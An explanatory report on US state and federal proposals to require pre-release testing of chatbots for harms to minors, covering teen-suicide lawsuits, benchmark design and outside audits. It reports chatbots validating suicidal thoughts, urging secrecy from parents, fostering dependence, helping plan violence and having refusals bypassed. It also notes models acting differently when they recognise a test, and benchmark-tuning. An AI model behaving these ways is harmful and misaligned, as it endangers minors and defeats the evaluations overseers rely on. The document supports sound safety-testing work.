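# Mandatory safety testing of chatbots for harms to minors before release: US law, proposals, lobbying and federal preemption

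## What led to calls for testing, and what would be tested?

A chatbot is an AI system that converses with a person in ordinary language, by text or voice. Several US states now regulate how chatbots may treat minors (people under 18), and some lawmakers want companies to check chatbots for harm to minors before releasing them. California's Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, goes part of the way by requiring a documented risk assessment before release.

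Most of the debate concerns companion chatbots, which state laws commonly define as chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Character.AI and Replika sell chatbots of this kind. The definition can also cover general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which write in the first person, use emotional language and can draw on earlier chats.

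The US nonprofit Common Sense Media found in July 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and that more than half used them regularly (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

### Three deaths

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. She had been using Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, most of them created by other users. Reporters for the television programme *60 Minutes* later read more than 300 pages of her conversations with one character, Hero. According to CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025), she told Hero 55 times that she felt suicidal.

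These details come from the chat records. Her parents' lawsuit makes further allegations, which Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* summarizes. They allege that Character.AI knowingly designed chatbots that encouraged sexualized conversations and manipulated vulnerable minors, and that Hero's role-play and constant affirmation cut their daughter off from her family. The company replied that it had "always prioritized safety for all users". Her father, Wil Peralta, told *60 Minutes* that parents place some trust in a company that offers an app to children, trust "that my child is safe, that this has been tested".

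Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, filed the first of these cases, against Character.AI, its two founders and Google. She alleges that he died as a result of long, intimate and sometimes sexual exchanges with a chatbot character based on *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 a federal judge let the suit proceed and declined, for the time being, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech (Payne 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*).

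The case never reached a jury, so no court has decided whether the conversations caused Setzer's death. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle it and suits from Colorado, New York and Texas. Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Character.AI had announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. A year later it filed for bankruptcy, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

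Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built an earlier chatbot at Google. CBS News reported that they left in 2021, after Google executives judged the prototype not yet safe for public release. Character.AI was on the market within about a year. The simplest argument for putting a safety check into law is probably that one company's decision to hold back a product does not stop a competitor from releasing a similar one.

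Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which makes a company liable for a defective product whether or not it was careless (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family.

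OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that Raine said he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. It also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. California named Adam's Law after him. In *A Victory for Children*, Senator Steve Padilla's office wrote that he died "after coaching by ChatGPT", which is the family's allegation and which no court has yet ruled on.

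The two accounts of the Raine conversations contradict each other less than they seem to, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give replies in between that make matters worse. A test that checked only for the crisis line would have counted each recommendation as a success.

The Raine suit is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco that could take years. In July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of suits might soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Many of the people in these cases were adults, and two of the eight cases that the lawyers described when they asked for coordination involved minors (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). But new suits over children keep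 coming. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing families, announced one over the death of a 15-year-old. That same week eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging insufficient safety testing among other complaints (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### The harms at issue

In December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 states wrote to thirteen AI companies about conversations between chatbots and children. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, reproduces much of the letter. The attorneys general had collected reports from parents, and most of what they describe falls under five headings:

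- encouragement of self-harm or suicide
- sexual content, including chatbots with adult personas that pursued romances with children
- encouragement of disordered eating
- emotional dependence, as when a chatbot claimed to be human and to feel abandoned so that the child would stay longer
- isolation from adults, as when a chatbot told a child to hide a relationship from their parents, or to hide that they had stopped taking prescribed medication

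These are parents' reports, so they don't show how often such replies occur, but they do show what a test would have to look for. Sexual content is much easier to find than dependence, because a reader can usually recognize it from a single reply. Dependence develops in the child over weeks, and a transcript offers only indirect signs of it, such as a chatbot pleading with a user who wants to log off.

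The attorneys general asked the companies to run safety tests on their models "prior to offering the models to the public". The tests would check for sycophantic and delusional outputs, meaning replies that flatter users or feed false beliefs. The attorneys general also asked for procedures to recall a model if the company cannot stop such outputs.

Someone also has to decide which replies count as failures. In August 2025, Reuters disclosed an internal Meta document with rules for the company's chatbots, under which "sensual" conversations with children could be acceptable. According to Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*, a Meta spokesperson blamed "erroneous and inconsistent" notes in the document, which the company later removed, and said that its actual policies prohibit content that sexualizes children. Even if the notes were errors, a chatbot tested against them could have passed despite having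 conversations that most parents would expect a test to catch.

Companion chatbots also have benefits. Users describe comfort, freedom from judgment and company when nobody else is awake, and many treat the chatbot as an addition to their friendships rather than a replacement. A chatbot that refused to discuss anything painful would get the best score on a test that counted only harmful replies, but it might not help a lonely 15-year-old at all.

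### Why a chatbot can produce them

A chatbot can produce a harmful reply that nobody at the company wrote. It runs on a language model, a program trained to continue text. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of an incomplete passage, and its internal connections are adjusted when it is wrong so that later predictions improve. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a separate chatbot bill, describes this process and notes that the training text typically spans the whole internet, from newspapers to science fiction to Reddit threads. That text includes love scenes, crash diets and expressions of despair. A model that has learned to continue a romance can continue one with a 13-year-old unless the developer takes steps to prevent it.

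An engineer cannot find a chatbot's harmful replies by reading its code, because no line of the code contains them. Someone has to test the chatbot by talking with it and reading its replies.

In a second stage of training, which makes the model useful, people rate its answers and the developer adjusts it to give more of the kind they rate highly. Because people tend to like being agreed with, this produces sycophancy, a bias towards replies that confirm what the user already believes or wants. A study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026 and cited by the committee, found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. After a single sycophantic exchange, participants were less willing to take responsibility in a quarrel or to repair it. Users also trusted sycophantic systems more and were more inclined to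 use them again, so a company that competes for users has a reason to leave the sycophancy in place.

That study's participants were dealing with interpersonal conflicts, so applying its findings to suicidal teenagers is an inference, though not a large one. If a teenager writes that nobody at home understands them, a sycophantic model will tend to agree.

Memory also affects what a chatbot writes. Within a conversation, the model bases each reply on everything that came before, so an hour of hopeless messages shapes what it writes next. Many chatbots also store information between sessions, which makes them better company and lets a theme from one conversation return in a later one. Garcia (2025) objected to this feature in particular when she testified to the US Senate, describing memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

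The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a paper by researchers at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London on how a chatbot's agreement and memory could work together. The chatbot's replies reinforce a user's distorted belief, the user writes back with more conviction, and the next reply reinforces it further. The researchers call the result an "echo chamber of one". Their argument concerns mental illness in general and is more a proposed mechanism than a measured effect in minors. If they are right, the worst replies will tend to come late in long conversations, and a test made of single questions would miss them.

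### Test, assessment, audit and certification

People in this debate use "testing" to mean four different things. To tell them apart, suppose a company has built Pip, a companion chatbot for ages 13 and over that remembers what its users tell it.

A pre-release safety test measures how Pip behaves. Playing a 14-year-old girl who gradually reveals that she wants to hurt herself, testers hold 200 long conversations with Pip. Raters then mark each transcript against a written rule. They find that Pip gave the number of the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in 194 of the conversations. In 11, it also promised to keep the matter from her parents. The test doesn't determine whether 11 is too many, which is a separate judgment.

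A risk assessment is a written analysis of what could go wrong, how likely and how serious each harm would be for a 13-year-old or a 17-year-old, and what the company will do to reduce it. Pip's maker might conclude that memory makes dependence more likely, and switch memory off for minors. A conscientious company would base the analysis on the 200 conversations, but a company could also write one from published research and its own opinions, without anybody having talked to Pip. Whether that would satisfy the law depends on how the law defines an assessment.

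In an independent audit, an outsider examines whether the company did what a law or standard requires. Six months after Pip's launch, for example, an auditor could confirm that the assessment exists and discover that a software update has switched memory back on for minors. No test before release could have caught that. But an auditor checks against the rule as written, so if the rule requires only an assessment, Pip can pass the audit while still promising to keep secrets.

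Under certification, an evaluator sets a pass mark, such as no more than two promises of secrecy in 200 conversations, and Pip can't be released until it meets that mark. Certification is the most demanding of the four because the company no longer makes the final decision about release. It is also the hardest to set up, because somebody has to choose the pass mark and defend it, and there is little evidence for a limit of two rather than five.

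A law can combine these tools. Adam's Law, for instance, pairs a risk assessment before release with independent audits, but does not require certification for release.

### State law and federal law

Both the states and Congress can regulate chatbots. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Lawyers call this preemption.

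How much of a state's law survives depends on what Congress writes. Suppose California required safety tests for chatbots, and Congress then passed its own chatbot law. If the federal law only set minimum requirements, companies would have to meet them and California could still require its tests. If it barred states from requiring more than the federal rules, California could no longer require the tests, even if the federal law required no testing.

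CBS News noted that no federal law covered the use or development of chatbots when *60 Minutes* broadcast its report in December 2025. President Donald Trump was already calling for a single federal standard to replace what he described as a patchwork of 50 state regimes.

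## How can a chatbot be tested for harm to minors before release?

To run a pre-release test, a developer lists the harms it wants to test for, writes scenarios in which they could occur, has a person or a program play the minor, and scores the transcripts. It then compares the scores with a pass mark, fixes any problems and tests again. Researchers have published several tests of this kind since 2025, but there is no common standard yet for any of the steps.

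### Writing the scenarios

A harm such as emotional dependence is too vague to score until somebody turns it into rules that a grader can apply to a transcript. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 22 such rules for users aged 13 to 17, written with the help of 12 US clinicians. Fourteen cover acute dangers such as suicide, abuse and eating disorders, six cover medical and therapeutic advice, and two cover the teenager's relationship with the chatbot.

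Some of the rules prohibit the chatbot from doing certain things, such as diagnosing an illness. Others require it to act, for example by responding when a teenager hints at suicide without using the word. A test needs rules that require action because a chatbot can obey every prohibition and still ignore a child in danger. A chatbot also does not earn a full pass if it takes several messages to mention a crisis line to a teenager in immediate danger.

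The rules grew out of 72 early scenarios, for which the clinicians noted what a chatbot should and should not do. The finished test has 106 scenarios. For each one, the clinicians filled in a form with the teenager's age and situation, the people around them, an opening message, the facts the teenager would hold back at first, and what a safe reply should include. A second clinician checked that each scenario sounded realistic. For Pip, the imaginary companion chatbot for ages 13 and over, a scenario might involve a 15-year-old who asks about sleep and reveals only later, and only if asked, that she has been hurting herself.

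Test scenarios have to differ by age. KORA, a public benchmark (a fixed set of test conversations with a scoring rule), uses the bands 7–9, 10–12 and 13–17, on the reasoning that the youngest children think concretely and trust authority, while teenagers often state a risk openly but mix it with questions of identity and social pressure. A medically accurate answer about where babies come from may suit a 16-year-old but be wrong for an eight-year-old, an example given in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026). The paper introduces KIDBench, a benchmark for ages 7 to 11.

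Arif and colleagues also show why a scenario must specify which adults are safe. They examined 65 replies to children whose parent or relative might be harming them. About a quarter simply recommended turning to a parent or family member. A grader given only the rule "refer the child to a trusted adult" would have passed these replies.

A test also needs conversations with users who are not at risk, because otherwise a chatbot that treated every sad message as an emergency could get a perfect score. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, developed at the mental-health company Spring Health, of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Ten of its 100 personas, or short profiles of imaginary users, are at no risk.

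### Playing the minor

Testing a chatbot on real children would expose them to the harmful replies that the test is looking for. Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) give this reason for using simulated children in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*. Adults can play the part, and researchers at Common Sense Media write prompts that imitate children's and teenagers' questions. But using people is slow and expensive, so most published multi-turn tests, which consist of whole conversations, use a second language model to simulate the minor.

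In SAFE-Teen, the program playing the teenager receives the scenario's current stage and the conversation so far, and writes a short message in a teenager's style. A fixed script would stop making sense as soon as the chatbot gave a reply the writer didn't expect. Each conversation runs for up to 20 exchanges, each consisting of one message and one reply.

The method also lets researchers isolate the effect of the teenager's behaviour. If Pip suggests telling a parent, for example, the program copies the conversation at that point, and the teenager agrees in one copy and refuses in the other. Everything before the split is identical, so a consistent difference in the scores comes from the refusal. Mock and colleagues used such branches to turn the 106 scenarios into 983 variants.

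In tests with simulated teenagers, chatbots' failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points when the teenager refused outside help. When the teenager pushed back against a chatbot's limit, failures rose by about 12 points both on diagnosing mental illness and on helping with substance misuse. These figures are for chatbots with no special instructions about young users. The same chatbots would have looked safer in a test whose simulated teenagers always cooperated.

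It is harder to tell how well a program imitates a teenager. Clinicians rated the SAFE-Teen simulator "very realistic" in seven of twelve assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five, but no teenagers checked its messages. For KIDBench, human annotators judged 70 of 100 simulated messages clearly childlike, 26 slightly off and 4 not childlike at all.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, report a more serious problem with an earlier version of VERA-MH. They set each simulated user to be more or less open about suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians who read the conversations perceived the intended level in only 36.5% of ratings. Users who reveal little are the hardest cases, so a test needs a simulator that can reliably portray them.

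### Scoring the replies

SAFE-Teen produced 32,555 conversations across 18 chatbots, too many for twelve clinicians to read. Like most such tests, it uses another language model as the grader. The grader checks one transcript against one rule at a time and gives the chatbot a pass, a partial pass or a fail. VERA-MH's grader instead answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with those about the worst failures, so the developer can see which question the chatbot failed.

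An AI grader is useful only if it agrees with experts. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic that equals 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In the VERA-MH study, six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one, and their agreement with one another was 0.77. The main AI grader's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

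Those averages hide some large errors. Depending on the model, the AI grader caught between 77% and 85% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus put in the worst category, "High Potential for Harm". The most common disagreement between two clinicians was over whether a case belonged in that category or in "Best Practice".

Other research suggests experts are much less reliable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a comparable scale. The researchers attributed this to principled disagreement about what makes a good reply, which they said training the raters more would not remove.

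The two findings are probably compatible. Spring Health's clinicians all worked for one company, trained together and followed a detailed form that had already settled many of the questions psychiatrists disagree on. High agreement therefore means that graders apply a rule consistently, which does not show that the rule is right.

A developer should also avoid using its own model as the grader, since a model may give higher grades to responses in its own style. Bentley and colleagues found mixed evidence of this bias and suggest combining the verdicts of several models.

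### What four benchmarks have found

The earliest benchmarks for children were simpler. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), developed at Singapore's government technology agency, tested whether six models would refuse unsuitable requests from children. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) separated ages 7–12 from 13–17, and *SproutBench* (2025) widened the range to 20 types of child-safety problem.

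*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is the only newer test that still relies entirely on single questions. It covers both children who use a chatbot and people who use one to harm children. The table compares it with the three tests already described.

| Benchmark | Size | Scoring | Grader agreement | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-Teen, by Mock and colleagues | 983 variants of 106 scenarios, up to 20 exchanges each | Pass, partial or fail on 22 rules | AI grader with clinicians: 0.66 on the replies that both scored | Failure rate of 43.3%, or 24.9% with instructions for teenage users |
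| VERA-MH, by Belli and colleagues | 100 personas, two conversations each, up to 30 turns | Four possible ratings on each of five dimensions | Clinicians with one another: 0.77. AI grader with clinicians: 0.81 (earlier version) | In 45 of 90 conversations in the earlier version, the chatbot failed to ask properly about suicidal thoughts or safety |
| CAREBench, by Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | 500 single prompts in 12 risk categories | 1 to 5, a weighted average of three AI graders | Parents with one another: 0.52. AI graders with parents: 0.55 | Failure rates from 2.3% to 58.0% across seven models |
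| KIDBench, by Arif and colleagues | 500 single prompts and 100 five-turn conversations | 1 to 5 on six dimensions | No direct check against expert scores | Average score 1.67 points higher when the model knows the child's age |

SAFE-Teen counts a chatbot as failing a rule in a scenario if it breaks the rule in any of the scenario's branches. This raises the 43.3% failure rate, which is not the share of conversations that went wrong. In the branches where teenagers accepted help, the rate was about 20%. The failures also vary greatly in severity, from offering a diagnosis to mishandling a crisis.

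Most of the serious failures seem to be omissions. In the VERA-MH study, the AI grader found 45 conversations in which the chatbot did not properly establish whether the user was in danger, and two in which it gave information about suicide methods. The models in that study are now old, but SAFE-Teen found the same weakness in much newer ones, which failed to respond to a teenager's risk of suicide 52% of the time when that risk was only implied.

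An overall score can hide a bad result on the harm that matters most. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate on CAREBench, at 2.3%, but it failed 26% of the prompts in which a child treats the chatbot as a therapist. Benchmarks can also disagree about the same model. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate on CAREBench, but Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that it ranked near the top on KORA for online safety and for physical and legal safety. The results probably differ mainly because eight of CAREBench's twelve categories concern people who use a chatbot against children. A company that could choose its own benchmark could therefore pick one on which its model scores well.

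A chatbot can also score well on CAREBench by refusing every request. In one test, graders accepted 99.9% of the replies from a dummy chatbot that gave the same refusal each time. CAREBench states that it does not measure excessive refusal and that developers should test for it separately.

### Choosing a pass mark

None of the four benchmarks sets a failure rate below which a chatbot is fit for release. CAREBench has a cut-off of 1.7 on its five-point scale, but it applies only to whether a single reply is acceptable, and the researchers chose it to match the judgments of human annotators. VERA-MH reports 20 numbers for each chatbot and no overall verdict, and Bentley and colleagues warn against misusing it as a "comprehensive certification". KORA combines the results of its tests of finished apps into a grade from A to E, but someone still has to decide which grade is good enough.

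For rare and grave failures, the difficulty is running enough conversations. Suppose Pip mishandles 1 crisis conversation in 2,000. The chance that any one conversation goes well is 1,999/2,000, so the chance that 300 in a row go well is

(1,999/2,000)^300 ≈ 0.86.

If a chatbot fails in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, a test of 300 conversations would miss the problem about 86% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 2,000, the developer needs about 6,000 conversations without a failure. As a rule of thumb, if *n* conversations produce no failures, the rate is probably below 3/*n*. A perfect result on VERA-MH's 200 conversations would therefore only support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 67. If one failure turns up, the developer needs about 9,500 conversations in total to support the claim that the rate is below 1 in 2,000.

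Even a rate of 1 in 2,000 matters for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Belli and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If each of them had one such conversation, 1 in 2,000 would be 600 people a week, counting both adults and minors.

Computing cost isn't much of an obstacle either. Belli and colleagues put the price of a full VERA-MH run at about $220 in May 2026, so thirty runs would supply 6,000 conversations for about $6,600. Checking the AI grader is the expensive part. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, a test that required 6,000 clean conversations would require 7,500. The grader also raises false alarms. In the VERA-MH study, it gave the worst rating in 3.9% of comparisons where a clinician had given a milder one. At that rate, people would have to read at least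 a couple of hundred transcripts even if the chatbot were flawless.

The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. Running 100 personas 60 times each produces 6,000 conversations but simulates only 100 different teenagers, so repeating the test won't reveal a danger that doesn't come up with any of the personas.

This arithmetic matters less now than it will as chatbots improve, because chatbots that fail a fifth of the time will fail even a small test.

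Long conversations need a separate calculation. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 200 turns is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18,

or about 18%. This holds only if the turns are independent, and they are not, because a chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. One harmful reply makes another more likely, so failures bunch together. For a given average rate, bunching means that fewer than 18% of conversations contain a failure. But the rate itself can climb as a conversation goes on, and then a figure measured over the first 20 turns would be far too optimistic for the next 180. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found such a decline in three models under persistent pressure, even when the simulated user's messages became milder. The only way to learn the figure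 for 200 turns is to run conversations of 200 turns.

### Fixing the chatbot and testing again

The easiest fix is a better system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Mock and colleagues tested 18 chatbots with and without a system prompt that said the user was 13 to 17, put safety first and discouraged dependence. Every chatbot failed less often with the prompt. The failure rate on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although many of the replies improved only from a fail to a partial pass. The prompt made no difference in tests involving indirect signs of suicide risk.

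The chatbots' written reasoning may help explain this result. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and another model checked it for signs that the chatbot had noticed the risk. When the chatbot showed no sign of noticing, 66% of replies failed. The figure was 58% when it noted the risk but did not plan everything the rule required, and 14% when its plan was complete. Some of the gap may arise because risks that are easy to notice are also easy to handle. Still, the gap suggests that a developer should instruct the chatbot in what to do about a warning sign, since telling it to watch for one may not be enough.

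A developer can also retrain the model. Arif and colleagues did so with about 22,000 replies that an AI grader had given full marks. Because the same grader had influenced both the training and the automatic scores, they also had three annotators each compare 90 pairs of replies. Each annotator preferred the retrained model to a strong competitor in more than half of the pairs.

Retesting a chatbot on the same scenarios would mostly show whether the developer had fixed its responses to them. VERA-MH generates new conversations for every run, but its personas are public and fixed, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a company could tune a chatbot to them. CAREBench withholds some of its prompts to check for this. A regulator that relied on a benchmark would also need to withhold some of the test material.

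Developers can fix some problems outside the model, such as by switching off memory for minors or transferring a user in crisis to a human. VERA-MH scores only the text of the replies, so it would give no credit for a pop-up with a helpline number. KORA's app tests add 22 checks of the product itself, including its sign-up process and account settings. A pre-release test should cover the finished product, because that is what minors will use.

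### What a test before release can't see

The deaths that led to these proposals followed months of conversation, which a test of 20 exchanges reproduces poorly. VERA-MH starts each conversation with no memory of the others. *RealCompanion* (2026) presents ten people's months-long exchanges with an AI companion. It cites research by Liu and colleagues, who concluded that no 20-turn session can capture how deeply people come to confide in a long relationship.

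Longer simulations can partly make up for this. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 432 relationships of 30 days each, in which the chatbot's memory carried over and the user's state of mind changed from day to day. They conclude that short tests overestimate safety, most of all for adolescents, and that estimates stabilize only after about 20 days or 140 turns.

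The study's main measure is the share of relationships in which the average safety score is still at least as good as on the first day. That share starts at 100% by definition, and ordinary variation in the scores would bring it well below that even if the chatbot never got worse. The study is therefore better evidence that a single day's score is unreliable than that chatbots deteriorate. Either conclusion would justify testing a companion chatbot over simulated weeks, with its memory switched on.

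A test covers only the version tested, and newer versions are not always safer. Herlin reports that GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 both scored below GPT-5.2 on KORA, and that Gemini 3 models scored below Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers can repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or its memory changes, but the new score is not comparable with the old one if the models that play the minor and grade the replies have also changed, which can happen without notice. Belli and colleagues suggest using models with downloadable weights for these roles, because a tester can keep an unchanged copy.

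A chatbot may also behave differently if a conversation looks like a test. Some language models have produced written reasoning that mentions this, and unrealistic simulated users can make a test easier to recognize. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at 2.9 out of 5 and noticed that they tended to repeat themselves. More realistic simulations would help. Testers can also search the reasoning text for mentions of testing, though the text may omit some of what influenced the reply. A stronger check is to score real conversations after release with the same rules and see whether the results match.

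Some users hide their age. A 13-year-old who has signed up as an adult will not trigger the chatbot's instructions for teenagers and may never mention school or parents. On KORA, telling models that they were talking to a child of a given age raised their scores by 26 points on average. On KIDBench, hints in the wording that the user was a child raised the average score by 0.89 points out of 5, about half the gain from stating the age outright. A developer can run every scenario with the age hidden and require the chatbot to reach the pass mark there too. It can also keep the cautious settings on for everyone until it has established that a user is an adult.

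A staged release can catch some of the failures that earlier tests missed. The company opens the chatbot to a small group, preferably of adults, and looks for problems before admitting more people. A few thousand users will soon produce more varied conversations than any set of personas. But a trial with adults won't show how the chatbot affects a 13-year-old, and once the company admits minors, it is in effect experimenting on them.

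Monitoring after release provides the best evidence, because it can follow real users' relationships with a chatbot over months, but it finds a failure only after a user has received the reply. VERA-MH's grader can already score real transcripts instead of simulated ones. Only the companies currently have those transcripts, and Herlin asks them to share anonymized usage data so that outsiders can study how children's reliance on AI develops. Anyone who receives the data would have to handle it carefully, since it includes children's most private conversations.

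## What have tests of chatbots already on the market found?

Researchers outside the companies can't read real users' conversations, so they test commercial chatbots by posing as users. Since 2025 several groups have opened accounts as teenagers, or sent chatbots messages about suicide and self-harm, and scored the replies. OpenAI has also begun publishing results from its own tests of how its models treat minors. The companies largely decided for themselves what to test before release, so these results are the best available evidence of how well voluntary testing works.

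### The tests of 2025

In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tested ChatGPT by posing as three fictional 13-year-olds. Bridget asked about suicide and self-harm, Sophie about eating disorders and Brad about substance abuse. The group wrote 20 prompts for each persona and sent each prompt 20 times. According to its report, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, 53% of the 1,200 replies were harmful, and 47% of the harmful replies suggested what to ask next. When ChatGPT refused to answer, the testers easily got around the refusal by saying, for example, that the information was for a friend.

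CBS News reported that ChatGPT typically warned the user and then gave a detailed, personalized plan for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. OpenAI's response did not dispute the test's figures, but said the company was still refining how ChatGPT handles sensitive situations.

The 1,200 replies came from only 60 prompts, so they show how consistently ChatGPT answered those prompts but very little about how it would answer others. The group also sent the repeated prompts through the API, which lets software send requests directly to a model. These requests bypass the app's age settings and parental controls, so the app might have done better.

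A finished app might also do worse than the developer version of the same chatbot. For the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), Canadian researchers made 420 multi-step attempts to obtain harmful content. They tested both the app and the developer version of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but only the app for Meta AI. The rate of harmful replies ranged from under 2% on the most resistant developer system to about two-thirds on the most permissive consumer app. The audit did not focus on minors, and the range reflects differences between companies as well as between versions, but it is still another reason to test the finished app.

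After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate compared it with the older GPT-4o. Futurism reported that GPT-5 did worse, with 63 harmful replies out of 120. In a sample of that size, chance alone can move the result by about nine percentage points either way, so a small gap between the two models would mean little. But the problem remained in the newer model, which answers a common objection to outside tests, that the company has already replaced the version tested.

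One prompt asked for a fictional suicide note addressed to the user's parents. GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 agreed. An adult novelist could have a good reason to request such a note, but the same request from a 13-year-old would be worrying. A chatbot can treat the two users differently only if it has some information about their age.

Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm mental health lab used teen accounts for their 2025 assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude. Experts posing as distressed teenagers sent thousands of messages. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* reports that the chatbots did better in short exchanges where the user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm. They were unreliable when the signs were subtler, including signs of eating disorders, depression and psychotic illness. The overall verdict was based on expert judgment, so it is hard to compare with later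 results, but SAFE-Teen's results show a similar weakness in much newer models.

Apps sold as mental-health support have done no better in journal studies. Moen (2026) collects several in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*. In one, none of 29 mental-health chatbots met the full standard for responding to a crisis. In another, a consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. When a user told GPT-4o that they had just lost their job, it supplied a list of tall bridges. These studies don't focus on minors, and a chatbot can miss the full standard because of a fairly small omission. A missing crisis banner is harder to excuse, because the company built the feature for that situation.

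### What changed in 2026

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published a test of how ten popular chatbots handle conversations about violence. Testers posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and collected more than 700 responses, roughly 70 per chatbot. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten helped plan attacks, and that Perplexity and Meta AI did so in nearly every exchange. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

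Only Anthropic's Claude reliably discouraged the would-be attacker, as thevergetoday's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* notes. This suggests that the other companies could have prevented much of this behaviour with existing methods. The test covers only violence, however, and a Claude model did much worse on CAREBench's therapy prompts than on the rest of that benchmark.

Chatbots have become better at noticing distress than at acting on it, for adults and minors alike. In October 2026 the AI data company Scale AI published DistressBench, a test of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that in about 35% of the test conversations, the model recognized a mental-health crisis but did not refer the user to a hotline or similar help. The title is misleading, because the 35% refers to conversations,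 not chatbots. The failure was most common in conversations of several turns, where the models kept offering sympathy. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes the same pattern. The Raine conversations suggest that even a referral is only a minimum.

The most useful outside test so far concerns ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, promising stronger protections, notifications to parents about dangerous chats and less friend-like behaviour. Common Sense Media's research arm sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, some before the launch and some after, so that it could see what the new mode had changed. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asks OpenAI to stop marketing it for now.

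Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, one of the harms that most alarmed the state attorneys general. It also largely stopped ending its replies with questions that keep a conversation going, but it still used other phrases that invite a teenager to stay, even in a crisis. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that the researchers gave it failing scores on three of the five severe harms they call "Red Lines" and found that some safeguards had got worse since the launch.

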